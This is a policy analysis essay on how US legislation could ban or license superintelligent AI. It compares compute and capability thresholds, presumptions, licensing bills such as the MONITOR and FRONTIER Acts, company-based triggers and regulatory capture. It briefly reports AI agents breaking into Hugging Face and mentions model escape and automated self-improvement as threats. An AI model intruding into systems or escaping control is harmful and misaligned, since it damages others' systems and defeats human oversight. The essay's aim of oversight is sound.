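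In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe it as the first bill to directly address the pace of development and recursive self-improvement. It would give new powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

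The draft allows such limits without setting them, so CAISI would choose the trigger. Compliance with a limit on growth would be difficult to measure over short periods. Suppose the agency allowed ten points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with the recent rate of 14. That is 2.5 points a quarter, but the 90% interval for o1-mini alone was five points wide, so officials might need a year or more to establish a violation. Like Amodei's waiting period, a limit on growth also would not cap capability. A company held to half the current pace would still reach any given level, but in twice the time.

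Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce. CAISI might cap training compute, or the number of chips a company uses to run automated researchers, and inspectors could check either against hardware records. As with any compute threshold, the agency would have to keep lowering the cap as software improved.

The draft provides for closer observation than the voluntary arrangements do. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because a model can start improving its successors without ever being released. Evaluators inside a company could also ask researchers about their week's work and notice if they no longer knew what had been done. Two rival proposals, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would instead rely on independent organisations for the testing.

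The sponsors plan emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. They also plan civil penalties, so a company that misjudged a vague oversight requirement would risk a fine rather than a prison sentence. States could adopt stricter rules. The sponsors include one Republican and may need more. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto would take about 30 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

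Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In that period, time horizons will grow about sixfold if they keep doubling every seven months, or about seventyfold if they double every 89 days.

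## Combining triggers: filters, presumptions and licences

A compute threshold is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger. A capability test is a better measure, but it requires a finished model and considerable judgment. Legislators can combine the two. They can use an easily checked measure to select projects, and then examine those projects closely, presume they are dangerous until the developer shows otherwise, or require a licence for all of them.

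### A filter followed by a test

The Senate's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 combines a filter with a test. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, anyone who trains a system with more than 10^26 operations would have to enter an Energy Department testing programme. They would have to hand over the code, training data and weights on request, and fines would start at $1 million a day. Because the threshold is used only to select who gets tested, the developer of a harmless system above it would lose time, money and some secrecy but could keep its product.

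An example with invented numbers shows what a second test adds. Suppose developers start 1,000 training runs in a year, and 5 of them would produce dangerous models. A compute filter flags 54 runs, including 4 of those 5. The second test detects 75% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Dangerous runs stopped (of 5) | Harmless runs stopped (of 995) | Tests needed |
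|---|---|---|---|
| Ban everything the filter flags | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| Ban only what both flag | 3 | 5 | 54 |
| Ban what the test flags, with no filter | 3.75 | 99.5 | 1,000 |
| Ban what either one flags | 4.75 | 144.5 | 946 |

The fractions are averages, and the last two rows assume that the test works equally well on runs the filter did not flag. In this example, the test alone is worse than the filter alone because it stops fewer dangerous runs and about twice as many harmless ones. Nearly all the runs are harmless, so even a 10% error rate means stopping many of them.

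The choice among the other rules depends on how bad it is to miss a dangerous run. Compared with banning everything the filter flags, requiring both flags spares 45 harmless runs but misses one more dangerous run. Someone who thinks one dangerous run is worse than 45 wrongly stopped ones should therefore prefer the filter alone. Banning on either flag stops even more dangerous runs, but it also stops 126 more harmless runs for each additional dangerous one. A supporter of a ban who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would readily accept that, but the rule also needs far more staff. If each test occupied a team for three weeks, the 54 tests needed when both flags are required would occupy about three teams for a year, and the 946 needed when either flag is enough would occupy about 55.

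The rule that requires both flags can never stop the fifth dangerous run, because the filter misses it and nobody tests it. That run might use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Officials could test a random tenth of the unflagged runs, but they would catch the dangerous one only 7.5% of the time and would wrongly flag about nine harmless models. They would do better to look for known ways around the filter, such as distillation.

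The test can only be run on a model, or at least a checkpoint, so "stopping" three dangerous runs may mean keeping three existing models from customers, which falls short of a ban on building them.

### Who has to prove it

Test results are often inconclusive, so a law has to settle which side loses when they are. Normally the government loses, because it has to prove its case. Under a presumption, the developer loses unless it can show that its model is safe or falls outside the law. Developers can rebut the presumption in the EU's AI Act but not the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

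In the invented example, suppose officials clear a flagged run only on strong evidence of safety. They might then clear 5% of the dangerous runs and 60% of the harmless ones. Of the 54 flagged runs, they would stop 3.8 dangerous and 20 harmless ones. Compared with the rule that requires both flags, this stops 0.8 more dangerous runs and 15 more harmless ones, or about 19 extra harmless runs for each extra dangerous one.

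A presumption is most useful when the developer can rebut it with a simple fact, for example that the model only forecasts the weather. For a strong general model, the presumption would work as a ban if officials demanded proof of safety, and would change very little if they accepted a few reassuring test scores.

The details of an exemption therefore matter as much as the presumption. *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), which the Institute for Law & AI sent to a Californian working group, sets out the choices. The developer might certify that it qualifies, or an outside body or a regulator might decide. An exemption can be permanent or temporary, and can depend on a formula or a weighing of factors. One example is an exemption for a model that has been in use for months without contributing to a particular risk. That is a sensible way to cut paperwork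 for chatbots, but a ban on superintelligence could not rely on it, because the danger would arise during those months of use.

### Licences and the standard behind them

Under a licensing system, everything above a low threshold needs permission, and the offence is going ahead without it. An agency decides each application against a standard. The applicant normally has to show that the standard is met, so licensing works as a presumption without requiring a criminal court to presume anyone's guilt.

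*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues for compulsory vetting of frontier models by comparing them to other products that American regulators check before release. The comparison supports vetting in general but is weaker for superintelligence. A drug company can test a new medicine on a few volunteers, and a bad result harms only them. Nobody knows how to run a similarly small trial of a system that might escape.

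The bill to ban superintelligence also includes charters for advanced AI, which work as licences. Tom's Guide reports that each model would need approval before deployment. The licences cover systems that might turn out to be dangerous, a much larger group than the systems Congress never wants, which the bill bans.

How strict a licence is depends on the standard for granting it. In June 2026, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It defined risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A developer could argue that superintelligence easily passes this test because it might cure most diseases and, by the developer's own estimate, has only a 1%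 chance of causing disaster. An agency applying such a standard might license the system that a ban is meant to prevent. To rule this out, Congress would have to set a maximum level of risk that no benefit could justify exceeding.

### Approval under MONITOR, verification under FRONTIER

Democratic senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the private "independent verification organizations" that do the assessments.

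Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, licenses the verifiers but not the models. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, the bill covers every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on richer developers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

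Trahan has since revised the bill, so far without Obernolte's formal support. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that she published an outline on 19 November but had not released the bill text a week later. The revision would let states keep stricter laws. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, it would also require companies to disclose, and have audited, their use of AI to build new models with little human involvement. The audits could give outsiders evidence they currently lack about how automated a laboratory has become. But FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, as Hashim and colleagues note, so an auditor could find that a laboratory had fully automated its research without finding that it had broken any rule.

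The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would both let the government block dangerous models, but MONITOR is much stricter if the agency is slow or unsure. In the invented example, a law like MONITOR would hold back all 54 flagged models until each had approval, while a law like FRONTIER would let companies release all 54 unless officials intervened.

MONITOR's approval applies at release, so it would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which included an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing internally. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. But under FRONTIER, large developers would still have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and officials could suspend a model's development as well as its deployment,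 according to *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* (Foundation for American Innovation).

Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that under the June draft, verifiers would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether the company followed them. That draft would not have required the company to act on their judgment, although an aide to Trahan said the final bill would. After the bill came out, Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that advocates this model of verification, still wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

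### What the White House asks for now

On paper, the Trump administration requires no approval. The president's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process and, according to ML Strategies, expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, says an earlier draft required a 90-day review before launch, which the signed order made voluntary and shortened to 30 days.

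In practice, companies have waited for permission. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, considers this effectively government approval. Hashim and colleagues likewise think MONITOR would in effect put current practice into law.

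Officials can pressure developers to comply with voluntary requests. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a standoff with Anthropic that ended when the government lifted export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House's SI (Super Intelligence) Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) explains that the order uses classified benchmarks to determine which frontier models it covers, whereas the state laws use compute. Secret questions are harder to train for, which solves one of the main problems with capability tests. But a company could hardly obey a criminal law whose threshold it was not allowed to see. Congress could publish the capabilities tested and the threshold score but keep the questions secret, as schools do with exams.

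An informal licence gives developers little to rely on. The White House shared its draft standards with the leading companies in late July but had not published them by the end of the month. A company that disagreed with a decision would have no formal refusal to appeal against, and competitors and the public could not tell why officials had approved a model.

### Triggers attached to the company

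A law can also apply to companies instead of models. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois. Such laws use gross revenue to identify the "large" frontier developers, which have the heaviest duties, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that Illinois's SB 315 applies only to the very largest developers and makes them pay for outside audits of whether they follow their own safety policies.

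Federal proposals use several other company tests. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that Anthropic gave to members of Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's plan to license AI companies the way regulators license national banks.

| Proposal | Company test |
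|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version, "large" developer | $50 million in revenue, and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| Anthropic's framework | More than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year spent on AI research |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
| National AI Charter Act | Any "AI company"; those worth $1 billion or more need approval from Congress |

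The FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's framework and the Kill Switch Act also have a test for the size or cost of the model. Jayapal's framework does not define "AI company", so on a broad reading a bank with its own fraud-detection software might need a charter.

Revenue is a poor guide to danger. The founders of Safe Superintelligence said in 2024 that they would sell nothing until they had built superintelligence, so a revenue test would exempt the one company committed solely to building what the ban forbids. Similarly, the Kill Switch Act, read literally, would not have covered GPT-6 Astra on its release, because nobody could have earned money from the model in the previous year.

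Total research spending is a better test. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made the general case for regulating companies. They argued that much of the risk comes from how a developer behaves across all its work, including how it protects its secrets and uses models internally, and that training compute is becoming a less reliable trigger. A spending test would also count the experiments that compute totals leave out, and officials would not have to assign each experiment to a model.

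Weil and colleagues disagreed, at least as of April 2025. They preferred compute thresholds combined with other measures, because the special problems of general-purpose models come from the models themselves, while their developers vary widely. Both positions have merit, but for different decisions. A company test can determine which companies must admit inspectors, but not which of their projects to ban, since even the largest developers mostly build harmless products. The test also becomes less reliable as training gets cheaper and smaller companies can afford to build dangerous models.

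### Choosing the line and moving it

The Californian working group listed three criteria for a threshold: when officials can determine it, whether they can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. Weil and colleagues added four more: how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to circumvent, how clear it is, and how well it stays accurate over time. They think compute does well on clarity and resistance to circumvention, while capability tests track risk more closely and adapt better. They therefore recommend compute as the first filter, with capability evaluations to complement it.

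Weil and colleagues regard updating as perhaps the most important part of an AI law, because any fixed number will become obsolete. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have adjusted its figures only for inflation. Legislators hesitate to let an agency change a threshold because it may surprise companies, extend its own power or lack the expertise. Weil and colleagues suggest regular reviews on a known schedule, a named and properly funded updater, and a clause stating the law's purpose to limit the changes the updater could make.

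One of their example purpose clauses would let updates cover models that are the most advanced to date in at least one field. That suits a reporting law, but in a ban it would raise the threshold as the frontier advanced. A ban would need a purpose clause requiring officials to keep the same level of ability prohibited and to lower the compute threshold as methods improved.

Reviews would also have to be frequent. The superintelligence bill's compute threshold would change once a year, according to The Standard. At the estimated rates of algorithmic progress, a threshold that was right in January would be between 3 and 60 times too high by the end of the year. The agency could set the threshold low enough in January to last the year, but in the meantime it would forbid more work that is harmless.

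### Discretion, capture and delay

These designs don't make the line any less vague, since they only leave it to an official to draw instead of the statute, but that has some value. An official can rule on a particular project before it starts and give reasons that the developer can challenge, so nobody has to guess what "superintelligence" means at the risk of 20 years in prison. Past decisions would also give later applicants some idea of where the line is, though less than usual because every new model differs from the last.

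Political abuse is harder to answer. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, as saying that broad rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers are the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. Anthropic's draft guards against this by letting only the Commerce Department act and requiring it to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

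Those protections would make the power much less useful against superintelligence. The government would have to prove its case, and a model that is dangerous mainly because it could help build a stronger one might pose no near-term risk. A better compromise might be to let the agency halt a project at once, but require the agency to justify the order to a judge within days. An abusive order would still do some harm, but it would not last long.

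Capture is a serious danger in an industry this small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. A private verifier that failed a client's model could lose that client, which would hurt its business. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for the ratings of the mortgage securities they issued. Under the July FRONTIER Act, verifiers could lose their licences for poor work, but PolicyRisk notes that they would also have broad immunity from lawsuits, and that their reports to the government would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether a verifier had been too lenient.

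The institute suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent at this scale. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* defends private verifiers on the grounds that adequate tests do not exist yet. Competing firms may well develop tests faster than one agency. But until adequate tests exist, a safety certificate means little, whoever issues it, and that is an argument for refusing approval in doubtful cases.

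Delay depends partly on staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that requiring models to be assessed before release works only if the agency can keep up with every frontier release. Congress would have to specify what happens when the agency misses its deadline. If the model is then approved by default, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through, whereas refusal by default would turn the backlog into a ban that nobody voted for. Supporters of a ban would probably accept the second error more readily.

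More staff would not help if approval comes after the model exists. Congress could require a licence before training and a further check before internal use, as the draft SAFE AI Act does. Officials would have to rely on a forecast when deciding whether to license training, but refusing a licence because of a forecast is easier to justify than imprisoning somebody because of one. They could also approve training in stages and stop it if a checkpoint looked worse than expected.

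### Whether a licence can amount to a ban

Common Dreams reports that Casar responded to Amodei's plan for testing and blocking models by calling for a ban instead. He has reason to distrust a licence, because an agency with the power to permit superintelligence may eventually do so. Under commercial pressure, it might also approve a series of slightly stronger models without ever deciding to allow superintelligence.

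Congress can prevent the first of these by limiting what the agency may license. Britain's 1990 embryo law did this by listing procedures that no licence could authorise. An AI statute could also bar licences for superintelligence and require applicants to show that their projects will not produce it. The statute would still need a definition, but officials would apply it to a written proposal and could refuse doubtful cases. They could prevent gradual approval by comparing each application with a fixed level of ability instead of the last model they approved.

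Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, expects "ban superintelligence" to become the slogan after the next shocking AI incident, when legislators will know less about the details and want to act quickly. He urges people to draft good legislation beforehand. A licensing law with an absolute exclusion could meet that demand, and Congress could pass the exclusion before agreeing on every test. Congress would be wise to keep the exclusion in the statute and leave only the tests to the agency, because a new administration can rewrite an agency's rules without asking Congress to repeal the ban.
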